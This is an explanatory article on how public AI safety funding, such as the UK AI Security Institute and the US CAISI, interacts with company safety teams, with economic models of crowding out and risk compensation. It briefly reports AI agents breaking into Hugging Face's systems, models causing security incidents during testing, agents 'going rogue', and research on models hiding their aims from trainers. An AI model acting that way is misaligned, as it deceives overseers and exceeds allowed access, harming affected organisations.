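# Publicly funded AI safety research and the safety teams inside AI companies

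## Who pays for AI safety research and what it produces

AI safety research is work to find, measure and reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems can do through misuse, through malfunction, or by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. Much of it concerns the models of frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) whose models are among the most capable at the time. These companies have internal safety teams that study, test for or reduce the risks of their own models. Governments fund research on the same risks at their own institutes and through grants to universities, nonprofits and companies.

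Publicly funded safety research and the work of company safety teams overlap a good deal. Before a company releases a model, its own staff test whether the model can help someone break into a computer network, and government scientists may run much the same test. The government's work might make the company's more productive, or it might lead the company to do less. This matters to a government with a limited budget, which gains little by paying for work that a rich company would have done anyway, unless the public version is better or easier for outsiders to trust.

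### Payers and places

The clearest example of a public payer is the British state, which runs the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It employs over 100 technical staff and aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its much smaller American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Among companies, Anthropic pays researchers to study, for instance, whether its Claude models could hide their aims from the people training them. Philanthropies also pay, but their money is private and should not be counted as public funding. Coefficient Giving, a US grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, invited applications early that year for about $40 million of technical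 safety research.

AI safety research can be funded by one kind of institution and carried out in another. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is part of a public university, UC Berkeley, but started in 2016 with a large philanthropic grant. Redwood Research, a nonprofit also in Berkeley, studies how people could use a powerful model safely even if the model were working against them. The UK government has offered outside researchers £5 million through UK AISI's Challenge Fund, in grants of up to £200,000 per project.

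Companies also contribute resources to public research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies models that it does not own, and it counts access to leading models before their release among its main assets, along with priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Neither appears in its budget at close to its real value. Some research described as public is therefore a joint product, and a company could reduce it by withdrawing access, even if public funding stayed the same.

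### What public money buys

In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press compared AI testing to car safety, where a US federal agency runs cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets standards. Car safety is a useful guide to the different things a public safety budget can buy.

One is general knowledge, meaning findings, theories and methods that a company must interpret and adapt before applying them to its product. In car safety, this includes research on how much force a human neck can take. In AI, an example is UK AISI's large experimental study of how conversational models persuade people, published in *Science*. A developer that reads it still has to find out whether the result holds for its own model and what, if anything, to change in training.

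A finished tool is software, a data set or a procedure that a company can use with little further research. The best-known public example is Inspect, the free software that UK AISI wrote for running tests on models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models much as a standard crash test is used to rate cars. Engineers can use it to find faults, and buyers and journalists can use it to rank models.

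Researchers also test particular models, and enough of these tests can add up to general knowledge. UK AISI tested the hacking skills of leading open-weight models (those whose files anyone may download) and of closed ones. It found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such tests add to general knowledge only if somebody publishes the results. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. A private report may still help the company whose model CAISI tested, but universities and rival developers can't learn from it.

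Public money also trains researchers, who can then leave for companies. If a doctoral student on a state grant later joins a company's safety team, taxpayers have paid for part of that company's training. Researchers also move from companies to public institutes. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and UK AISI has senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since experienced researchers are scarce, a public institute that hires one may well be taking that person from a company. Companies usually have the advantage in hiring. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

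### Adding to company work or replacing it

Public research complements a company's own safety work if it makes that work more productive, which gives the company a reason to do more of it. It is a substitute if it does a job that the company would otherwise have done itself, which gives the company a reason to do less. The same research can be both. For example, a free set of tests saves a company from writing its own, and it may also help the company's staff find more faults each week.

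Public research crowds out a company's own safety work if it causes the company to do less of it, and crowds it in if it causes the company to do more. DSIT (2025) cites an estimate that each £1 of public funding for research and development draws in an average of £2 of private funding for it. This is weak evidence about AI safety because the average covers every field of research. It also counts private research of any kind, and an AI developer could respond to public research by hiring more people and having them all work on making its models more capable.

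The definition of crowding out requires public funding to cause the company's cuts, which is hard to show. A company might shrink its safety team because it has a new chief executive or because a rival has released a better model. If the public budget grew in the same year, the result would look the same as crowding out.

Crowding out can also leave everyone safer. In a hypothetical case, five developers would each spend four staff-years writing software to test their models, 20 in total. A public institute instead spends six staff-years writing this software and gives it away, and each developer needs one staff-year to adapt it to its own systems. The companies' effort on this task drops from 20 staff-years to five. If the public software is as good as what they would have written, their testing is no worse and they have 15 staff-years to spare.

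The effect on safety effort and on safety itself depends on what the companies do with those 15 staff-years. If they move the staff to another safety problem, their total safety effort is unchanged and safety improves. If they move the staff to product work, their safety effort falls by 15 staff-years, which is crowding out under any definition. Safety then stays the same if the public software is as good as the private versions would have been, rises if it is better or if a sixth developer that would never have written its own adopts it, and falls if it is worse. Safety can also fall if five separate tools would have caught different faults, while the single shared one misses the same fault in every company's model. A drop in company effort therefore does not by itself show that public money did harm. Judging that also requires evidence about the quality of what replaced the companies' work.

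Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge, and firms build it largely by doing research themselves. A published method for detecting deception in a model is free to all developers, but a developer needs people who can judge whether the method is sound, rerun it on the company's own model and notice when it fails. A company that closed its safety team because good outside research was free might lose the ability to use that research.

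These outputs, as defined, may affect a company's own safety work in different ways, so each needs to be considered separately. General knowledge is useful only to skilled staff, so it probably complements a strong internal team and does little for a company without one. A finished tool looks more like a substitute because it can take over a whole task, though somebody still has to know what a passing result means. A benchmark saves a company the work of designing a test, but a public ranking may push the company to work harder on whatever the benchmark measures. Government tests of a particular model may repeat what the company has already done, but the company cannot supply an independent verdict on itself, and government testers may know things about weapons or hostile states that company staff have no clearance to see. Public spending on researchers could lower a company's hiring costs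 by training more people or raise them by competing for the same ones. These expectations are based on the nature of the outputs, and evidence could overturn any of them. If the effects do differ in this way, an average across all public safety research could be near zero and hide large effects in both directions.

### The sums involved

On 24 October 2026, four days before its annual Budget, the UK government announced a package of about £600 million for AI. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the announcement followed months in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had caused security incidents during testing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for UK AISI to spend on research, tests of new systems and technical standards.

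That is about a fifth of the package, and most of the rest is not AI safety research in the sense used here. The largest item is £165 million for biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid use of their models and presumably cost the companies less than their face value. Another £130 million goes to cyber defence, and there is money for chip design, regional mayors and a prize for public-service software. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade body techUK, puts the whole package at over £700 million, with more than £415 million under the heading of AI security. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also records £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents, systems that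 carry out long tasks on their own, go rogue. A headline total for "AI security" is therefore at least three times what Britain spends on studying the models themselves.

The £120 million is still large compared with UK AISI's existing budget. In October 2025, DSIT planned to provide £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, which DSIT said was enough to maintain current operations. The Treasury set a three-year term for its grant to a separate AI Economics Institute but no term for UK AISI's. If the £120 million were also spread over three years, it would raise UK AISI's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

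American public spending on the equivalent body, CAISI, is far smaller. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts the latest appropriation for its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, at $1.85 billion. Of this, $55 million was for AI research and measurement, and CAISI got $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, and he offered an amendment to that effect but withdrew it. By November the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards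 for Super Intelligence, and its funding was still $10 million.

Burke puts that at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. The ratio fits the planned £60 million (roughly $80 million at the October exchange rate), so it leaves out the new £120 million. Transformer's earlier figure of "almost six times" looks too low given the official numbers. Neither ratio covers all public spending on AI safety in the two countries, because the US National Science Foundation, for example, also funds safety research in universities.

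Canada's government set aside C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which it opened in November 2024. That is an average of C$10 million a year, less than the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gets. The European Union's spending is harder to isolate because its research programmes mix safety with other work on AI, but in 2025 the European Commission offered roughly €9 million for outside technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models.

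Company budgets are much larger. A Reuters report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA compared the British package with the operating expenses of Anthropic alone, which were more than $12 billion in 2025. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the company's accounts show revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for that year, which implies costs of about $12.65 billion. The same calculation gives about $17 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $94 million a day, which is more than UK AISI's planned budget for a whole year.

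This is total spending, so it reveals very little about spending on safety. More than half of the 2026 figure, $8.95 billion, went on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and that includes the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Frontier developers publish no audited safety budgets. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, but outsiders can't tell from that duty how much the company spends on responsible development.

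It is unclear how to draw up such a budget anyway. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it is also part of making a product that businesses will buy. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay may cost more than a year of salaries without appearing under any safety heading.

Anthropic has not published how much it spends on safety research, so the amount could be higher or lower than UK AISI's budget. If 1% of Anthropic's 2025 costs went to safety research, it spent about $126 million, over one and a half times UK AISI's planned annual budget. If the share was 0.1%, it spent under $13 million, and UK AISI alone outspent it about six to one. When a company doesn't publish this figure, outsiders have to judge its safety effort by things they can count, such as the staff on its safety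 teams and the papers they publish.

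## Economic theory: when public research raises or lowers a company's own effort

Economic models can show which facts about a company and a piece of research determine whether public funding raises the company's own safety effort, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. They can't show how much the company would have spent on safety if governments had funded less research. Even if Anthropic or OpenAI published a safety budget, it wouldn't show this either.

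### Why companies do too little research

The economist Richard Nelson argued in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) that a firm pays for research only as long as it expects to earn the money back. Basic research often proves useful in industries the firm has no part in, so society gains more from it than the firm does, and the firm does less of it than society would want. Decades later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson thought most of the article was still right, including the claim that nobody can predict which inventions basic research will make possible. He had been partly wrong about patents, because some researchers had since patented basic results.

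Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons why firms underinvest in research. Research is risky, a firm can't easily keep its benefits to itself, and a result costs the same to find whether one firm uses it or a hundred do. Suppose a firm finds, after expensive tests, that a metal resists high heat. To collect the full value of the discovery, it would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that property, and also the next inventor who tests related metals because of it. No patent law could make this possible. Selling the knowledge privately is also difficult, because a buyer can't judge what it is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research and concluded that government, or some other body not run for profit, would have to finance some research.

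He also noticed that a firm that does keep a discovery to itself creates a different loss, because fewer people use the discovery than could. This matters a great deal in AI safety, because if one developer found a cheap way to detect deception in its models and kept it secret, its rivals' models would stay as dangerous as before. Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, write that governments have two basic tools, subsidising research directly and strengthening property rights in the results. Stronger property rights would give a developer more reason to look for safety methods, but would also let it withhold them from rivals who wouldn't pay.

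Some kinds of safety research have this problem more than others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, contrasts exploratory research with small improvements to established techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies have refined that technique extensively themselves. Trout suspects that too little exploratory safety research gets done, because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. He calls public grants essential for this kind of research. Trout, who works for a company that sells insurance for AI, also proposes compulsory insurance, with an insurer that would do safety research on behalf of all developers.

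Terence Kealey thinks research would do better with no government support at all, according to *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of his 1996 book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Nelson and Arrow showed that companies left alone will do too little research, but this doesn't quite answer Kealey, because a government closes the gap only if companies don't cut their own research in response.

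### Public supply and private supply

Economists call something a public good if many people can benefit from it at once whether or not they have paid. Openly published safety research comes close, and so does an industry's reputation. Trout argues that an accident at one AI developer could damage all of them, much as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and that each developer is therefore tempted to rely on the others' care.

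In "On the Private Provision of Public Goods" (1986), Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian model how government spending on a public good affects voluntary contributions to it. Contributors in their model care only about the good's total supply. Suppose the government takes £10 in tax from each contributor and spends it on the same good. If everyone was already giving more than £10, each person now gives exactly £10 less, and the total doesn't change.

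How much public funding displaces private contributions depends on who pays the tax. If the money comes from people who weren't contributing, the total rises. Contributors benefit from spending they didn't pay for, so they cut their own gifts by less than the public adds. The total also rises if someone's tax is larger than their gift. Most taxpayers don't run AI companies, so a state that funds safety research is mainly taxing non-contributors, and displacement is partial. The model also assumes that public and private contributions are interchangeable, which is plausible for money given to a lighthouse but much less so for research.

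### Three cases with numbers

A company pays for safety because an accident would drive away customers and bring lawsuits, or because its leaders care about safety. In each of the following cases, a company chooses its own safety effort, $e$, while a government supplies 4 units of public research ($g = 4$). The number $V$ is the strength of the company's interest in safety. The units are arbitrary.

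Take a finished tool first, for instance testing software that does the same job as the company's own engineers. Safety is then simply $e + g$, and the company maximises

$$V\ln(e+g)-e.$$

The logarithm makes each extra unit of safety worth less than the one before. One more unit is worth $V/(e+g)$ to the company and costs 1, so the company adds effort until that value falls to 1. It therefore chooses $e = V - g$, or zero effort if $V$ is smaller than $g$. With $g = 4$, a company with $V = 10$ cuts its effort from 10 to 6 and safety stays at 10, so the government has spent 4 units to save the company 4. A company with $V = 3$ cuts its effort from 3 to zero, but its safety rises from 3 to 4 because the public tool provides more safety than the company would have paid for. Of the two companies, public money improves safety only at the one that stops its own safety work.

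Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gets the same pattern from a much fuller model. One company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers, and both the supplier and the businesses can pay for safety training. Each business spends

$$k^{*}=\max(0,\;k_m-n^{\rho}),$$

where $k_m$ is the safety training it wants in total, $n$ is what the supplier has done, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, discounts the supplier's training for being less suited to the business's needs. If $\rho$ is 0.5, 16 units of the supplier's training replace only 4 of the business's own. When the supplier does more, the businesses do less, but the combined level never falls, and it rises once they have stopped paying altogether. A public institute that did the supplier's share would presumably have the same effect on them. Tsoy's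 model covers everyday errors, such as a chatbot's bad advice about cancelling a booking, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

Now suppose that the government supplies general knowledge. It does nothing on its own, but makes each unit of the company's effort more productive. The company maximises

$$V e(1+ag)-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{2}.$$

Here safety is $e(1+ag)$, where $e$ is the company's effort, $g$ is the amount of public research, and $a$ is absorptive capacity, the company's ability to use outside research. Every unit of safety is worth the same amount, $V$, but each additional unit of effort costs more as the team grows, as it would if good researchers were scarce. The company's best choice is $e = V(1+ag)$. With $V = 10$, $a = 0.1$ and $g = 4$, public research makes effort 40% more productive, so the company raises effort from 10 to 14 and safety nearly doubles. If $a = 0$, the company cannot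 use the research and effort stays at 10.

The last case keeps the same knowledge and absorptive capacity of 0.1, but the company aims for a safety level of 10 and sees no benefit in exceeding it. A company might behave this way if a regulator set a standard, or if its managers released each model as soon as it passed an internal threshold. Each unit of effort now yields 1.4 units of safety, so the company needs only 10/1.4, or about 7.1, units of effort and cuts its effort by 29%.

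| Public research | What the company wants | Effort without and with it | Safety without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished tool | Strong interest in safety ($V = 10$) | 10, then 6 | 10, then 10 |
| Finished tool | Weak interest in safety ($V = 3$) | 3, then 0 | 3, then 4 |
| General knowledge, $a = 0.1$ | As much safety as pays ($V = 10$) | 10, then 14 | 10, then 19.6 |
| General knowledge, $a = 0$ | As much safety as pays ($V = 10$) | 10, then 10 | 10, then 10 |
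| General knowledge, $a = 0.1$ | A fixed level of 10 | 10, then 7.1 | 10, then 10 |

General knowledge with $a = 0.1$ is a complement in production in both of its rows, since it makes the company's researchers 40% more productive, but effort rises in one row and falls in the other. Better research gives a company more safety for each hour of work, which is a reason to do more, but it also leaves less work to do before the company is satisfied. The net effect depends on how quickly the value of further safety to the company falls as safety increases. Effort goes up if a 1% rise in safety lowers the value of the next unit by less than 1%, and down if it lowers it by more. The extremes are a constant value per unit, where effort rises, and a fixed target, where it falls. With a logarithmic benefit, the value falls by exactly 1% and effort doesn't change.

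A company's response therefore depends on more than whether public research provides general knowledge or finished tools. It also depends on whether the company treats safety as something to keep improving or as a standard to meet, and that could differ between teams in the same company. The people who check a model before release may be working to a threshold while their colleagues in long-term research are not.

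### Doing research in order to learn from it

So far this section has treated absorptive capacity as fixed. The idea that firms build it through their own research comes from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's "Innovation and Learning" (1989). In their model, a firm's useful knowledge is what it discovers itself plus a share of what rivals, universities and government laboratories discover, and that share grows with the firm's own research. More outside research therefore reduces how much knowledge the firm has to produce itself, but also makes it more worthwhile to employ people who can use what others discover. Cohen and Levinthal expected the second effect to be strongest where outside knowledge is difficult to absorb or far removed from the firm's particular needs.

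Suppose that in the finished-tool case, the company with $V = 10$ can use only a share $a$ of the public research, its absorptive capacity, so that safety is $e + ag$. If $a$ is fixed at 0.5 regardless of the company's effort, effort falls from 10 to 8. But if $a = 0.05e$, a team twice the size can use twice as much. Safety is then $1.2e$, and the company keeps its effort at 10, which raises safety to 12. Since $a$ is again 0.5 at that level of effort, the company makes the 2 extra units of effort only because effort lets it use more of the public research.

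In this example, the incentive to learn from outside research only cancels the incentive to free-ride on it. Effort can rise only if absorptive capacity grows more than proportionally with the size of the team. That is possible if a small team can barely follow the outside research while a larger one can rerun and extend it. With $a = 0.005e^2$, for instance, effort rises to about 11.9. If the first few researchers can absorb most of what is useful, extra staff add little and effort falls. Cohen and Levinthal showed only that outside research can raise a firm's own spending, a possibility earlier economists had tended to overlook.

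Their second article, "Absorptive Capacity" (1990), adds that what a firm can learn depends on what its staff already know, so a firm that drops out of a fast-moving field may later fail even to recognise an important result. The loss may take several years to show, and a company that plans only one product ahead will ignore it.

The learning motive is weak for software that works as soon as an engineer installs it. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, makes a similar distinction. Its economic case for exploratory public research gives more weight to how such research complements and guides companies' own applied work than to spin-off products that may compete with that work.

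### Safer systems and bolder use

A company can also respond to public research by keeping its safety budget the same and releasing more powerful models. Economists call this risk compensation. In the standard example, Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that American drivers largely offset compulsory car safety features by driving more dangerously, but many later studies of other safety measures found little or no such effect. Arrow had earlier described a related problem, that fire insurance weakens the owner's motive to prevent fires.

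A simple model shows how far risk compensation could go in principle. A company has no safety staff and relies on safety work by others, $S$. It chooses how capable a system to deploy, $C$, and the chance of catastrophe is $C/S$. If there is a catastrophe the company gets nothing. If there isn't, it gets $C + k$, where $k$ is the value it places on carrying on without the system. It therefore maximises

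$$(C+k)\left(1-\frac{C}{S}\right),$$

and its best choice is $C = (S-k)/2$, or no deployment at all if $S$ is smaller than $k$.

Suppose $k$ is 2. With 4 units of outside safety work, the company deploys a system of capability 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 25%. With 8 units, it deploys a system of capability 3, and the chance rises to 37.5%. With only 2 units, it deploys nothing because the system would be too dangerous to use, so there is no risk. Similarly, aeroplanes as unreliable as the Wright brothers' first ones would kill hardly anybody today, because people would refuse to fly in them.

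The result depends heavily on the assumption that the company can always gain by deploying something more capable. If technology, money or a regulator kept capability at 1, doubling the safety work would halve the chance of catastrophe, from 25% to 12.5%. Risk compensation is a serious worry only where fear of accidents holds a company back. A company that already builds the most capable model it can and releases it at once cannot respond to safety research by building something more capable or releasing it sooner. Anthropic's disclosure that it delayed training a model over security concerns suggests that safety at least sometimes holds companies back, and it might do so more often as models become more dangerous.

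The company must also believe that the system has become safer. If it overestimates a weak fix, it will take too much risk in deploying the system. A public test that uncovers a danger has the opposite effect, because it gives a company that thought its model was safe a reason to hold it back. By this reasoning, publicly funding research to find faults is less risky than funding research to fix them, provided the company hears about the faults and takes them seriously.

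### Subsidies in a race

Competition makes these effects harder to predict. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win the race, while spending on safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. The equations have no simple solution, so the researchers compute the outcome numerically for many combinations of assumptions.

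If a government makes computing cheaper for every AI developer, the risk of disaster could rise or fall, depending on how much harder models become to keep safe as they get more capable. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and every developer doubles both amounts. If a 1% gain in performance lowers safety by 0.5%, each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 19%. If the same gain lowers safety by 1.5%, the odds get about 16% worse.

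In this model, a very large subsidy to a single developer makes disaster almost impossible, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer can afford to concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may do harm. Jensen and colleagues also let developers disagree about how expensive safety is, and treat those who think it is expensive as more cautious. Subsidising a much more cautious developer typically makes everyone safer than giving the same subsidy to its competitors, but if the developer is only somewhat more cautious, the subsidy often makes things worse.

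*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of follow-up work by the same three researchers, compares three policies a government could use: subsidising only the inputs to safety research, subsidising all of a developer's spending if an auditor certifies that its plans meet a safety threshold, or penalising developers that miss the threshold. All three promote safety better than subsidies for computing that developers can use as they like. The certified subsidy and the penalty can cost considerably less than the subsidy for safety inputs and achieve considerably more safety.

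The fixed-target case suggests why. When safety inputs get cheaper, a developer can reach the same safety level for less and spend the savings on performance. It can't do this when the payment depends on the safety level it reaches. Developers might welcome penalties if their rivals faced them too, because each could then be careful without falling behind. All this assumes that an auditor can measure safety, since with a poor audit the government would be paying developers to pass the audit rather than to be safe.

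Free public research is closest to a subsidy for safety inputs, which is a weaker policy than either a certified subsidy or a penalty. The usual spillover argument favours this weaker form of help. For example, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) recommends lowering the cost of research. But some public research is about how to measure safety, and neither a certified subsidy nor a penalty would work without it.

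It also matters where a company gets the resources for safety research, and where it moves them if it cuts that research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that could take computing power for extra safety research either from its customers or from its work on more capable models. Both options allow the same amount of safety research, but taking the computing power from capability work also delays dangerous models, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. The drawback is that customers wait longer for better models. By the same logic, a company that cuts its safety research because of public research, and moves the computing power into capability work, brings dangerous models forward, even if the public research makes up for the lost safety research.

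A subsidy for safety does little to slow companies down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through a period in which AI increasingly automates its own development, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule makes each company put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the chance falls to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research brings it down to 4.1%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are illustrations and not estimates. The comparison still shows a limit of safety spending, which leaves each company with as much to gain from arriving first.

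### Paying for what companies would do anyway

In September 2026, a version of the displacement argument appeared in an online debate about which AI safety work donors should fund. On this view, companies do as much safety work as their commercial interest justifies, so anyone who pays for more of the same mostly saves them money. Donors should therefore fund work that no company would soon do for itself, such as ambitious new approaches to alignment or campaigns for regulation. The argument was about private donors, but it applies equally to governments.

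It is correct for a finished tool and a company with $V = 10$. It is wrong for the company with $V = 3$, which would never have reached 4 units of safety on its own. It is also wrong for general knowledge that makes a company's own researchers more productive, unless the company is working to a fixed target. Most public research reaches several companies at once. If one has a $V$ of 10 and another a $V$ of 3, the same tool cuts their combined effort from 13 to 6 but raises the second company's safety from 3 to 4. The first company's safety stays at 10, so someone who looked only at that industry leader would conclude that the public money had achieved nothing.

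A publicly funded tool that the leading company would have written itself a year later still gives that company an extra year of use, which is a long time in an industry that replaces its best models every few months. Outsiders may also do the same task differently, and the argument's proponents accept that people who care about the worst risks might do it better than a team aiming for a good score on some visible measure of safety.

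Their second argument is about public alarm. Accidents and near misses frighten companies, voters and governments into doing more about safety. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and afterwards developers had stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. Research that prevents such incidents also prevents the alarm, so in the long run it may achieve nothing. It may even do harm if only a large but survivable accident would lead to a treaty.

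In the finished-tool case, this makes $V$ depend on how many incidents people see. If incidents depend only on how safe the systems are, the company reaches the same safety level with or without public research, as long as it still does some work of its own. Public research lowers safety only if it hides problems more than it removes them. Suppose a public tool suppresses embarrassing failures, which lowers $V$ from 10 to 8. The company's effort then drops to 4, and safety drops from 10 to 8.

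That could happen, but only if early incidents are mild enough to survive, people draw the right lesson from them, and governments act before systems are capable of irreversible damage. The argument also leaves out the harm that the incidents do. Alarm doesn't require an accident, since a government institute can make the same danger visible with much less harm by publishing the dangerous behaviour it finds in a laboratory. If alarm drives safety effort, the case is strong for public testing with published results and weaker for research that only makes models look better behaved.

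### Uneven adoption

Another argument from the same debates is that, without regulation, more safety research would make the leading company more dangerous. Only cautious companies would adopt the new safety methods, which take time and computing power, so they would fall behind. Investors favour whoever is ahead, and better models help to build the next ones, so the gap would widen until a reckless company led the field. On this view, the research money would do more good if it went to campaigns for regulation.

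Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most measures to manage AI risks are indeed still voluntary, although 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices law. The argument also requires companies to differ enough in caution, which has to be established with evidence about the companies rather than with an economic model.

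The argument's weakest step is the claim that safety research slows down the companies that use it. A new test that takes weeks to run does slow a company down, but a free tool saves time if it replaces one the company would have written itself. Companies with their own safety teams save more time this way because they would otherwise do more of this work. Some safety methods also improve the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models easier to use and less likely to cause harm, so even a company with no interest in safety had good reason to adopt it. The argument therefore applies to methods that slow a company down and have benefits customers don't notice.

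Even for those, rivals may not react as the argument predicts. When one company in Gan's racing model slows to the pace that is best for all of them together, the others slow down too, but only partway. Gan warns that this result depends on how the market rewards the winner, and in any case one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

If only cautious companies use a piece of research and it lowers their costs, it works like a subsidy to them. Jensen and colleagues found that such subsidies tend to improve safety when the recipients are far more cautious than their rivals, but often reduce it when they are only a little more cautious.

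A government could remove the unevenness by making adoption compulsory, as proponents of the argument want. A company facing a binding legal minimum is close to the fixed-target case, where better public research lowers the company's own effort without lowering its safety. The reckless company would have to do more than it does now, and public research would make compliance cheaper. Regulators would also need a reliable way to tell whether a company had met the standard, and researchers have yet to develop one for many of the risks of advanced AI.

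## Evidence from other industries

Since the 1950s, economists have studied how companies in industries from aircraft to pharmaceuticals respond to public research money. Their studies can show which of the responses in the economic models happen in practice. But they don't cover AI safety, and most of them measure a company's total spending on research and development (R&D), or its patents, rather than one kind of research.

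### Separating cause from coincidence

Firms and industries that get more public research money often spend more of their own too, but this proves little about the effect of public money, because governments and companies tend to choose the same fields. Once biologists could splice genes, for example, public agencies and drug companies both had good reason to spend more on genetics, so their budgets would have risen together even if neither had affected the other. Economists can't tell from the figures alone whether public money affected private spending or both had a common cause, which they call an identification problem.

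The same problem arises between firms in one field. Agencies tend to give contracts to firms that are already good at research, and some firms do extra research beforehand to improve their chances of winning one. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviews 35 years of studies on this question. In one of them, from 1984, Frank Lichtenberg found that US firms with more public R&D contracts generally also spent more of their own money on R&D. But when he looked at how each firm's spending changed over time, the relationship turned negative. Apparently the firms that attract contracts spend more on research anyway, though errors in the data may have pushed the second result downwards.

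Following firms over time doesn't help if the common cause is new, as gene splicing was. Economists therefore look for an instrument, something that changes public funding but has no other connection with company research. If company research rises and falls with the instrument, public funding is probably the reason. Scott Wallsten studied a US programme of research grants for small businesses, and his instrument was the total budget from which each firm could have won a grant. He concluded that the grants displaced the firms' own R&D almost dollar for dollar, but he had the necessary figures for only 81 firms, all listed on a stock market.

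### What the reviews found

David and colleagues start from a simple model of a firm's research budget. The firm ranks its possible projects by expected return and funds them in order until the next one would earn less than it costs to finance. Financing costs rise as the firm spends more, since it uses its own profits first and then has to borrow or sell shares. A publicly funded test facility may make the next project cheaper, a public discovery may make it more promising, and public money for a competitor may make it less promising. If several of these happen at once, the change in the firm's spending shows only their combined effect.

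The review covers 33 sets of results, 11 of which show public money replacing private money on balance. Nine of those 11 came from the 19 studies of firms or smaller units, such as single laboratories, and only two came from the 14 studies of whole industries or countries.

David and colleagues call the findings ambivalent and decline to draw a general conclusion, despite the two-to-one majority. The studies cover different countries, decades and kinds of funding, and few of the researchers specified the policy change they were trying to evaluate. Averaging the effects of a defence contract for an American aircraft maker and a subsidised loan for a Spanish firm wouldn't reveal much about either.

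In studies of whole industries, public and private research funding can look complementary simply because industries with more research opportunities attract more of both. But a study of a single firm that cut its research would miss any other firms that built on publicly funded discoveries.

Rising pay can also make public and private spending look complementary. According to David and colleagues, Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that increases in US public R&D spending significantly raised the average pay of scientists and engineers. He suggested that much of the money was a windfall for people who already worked in research, and that companies did less research because it now cost them more. Suppose public hiring raises researchers' pay by 10%, and a company increases its spending on researchers from $10 million to $10.5 million. An economist who counted only dollars would see a 5% rise and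 call it crowding in, even though the company now employs about 4.5% fewer researchers.

A company's total R&D spending can also hide a change in what the company studies. In a 1982 study of 275 US firms, Albert Link found that public R&D funding was associated with more private R&D overall, but with less basic research and more product development. Most studies of total R&D would miss a similar shift from safety to capability work at an AI developer.

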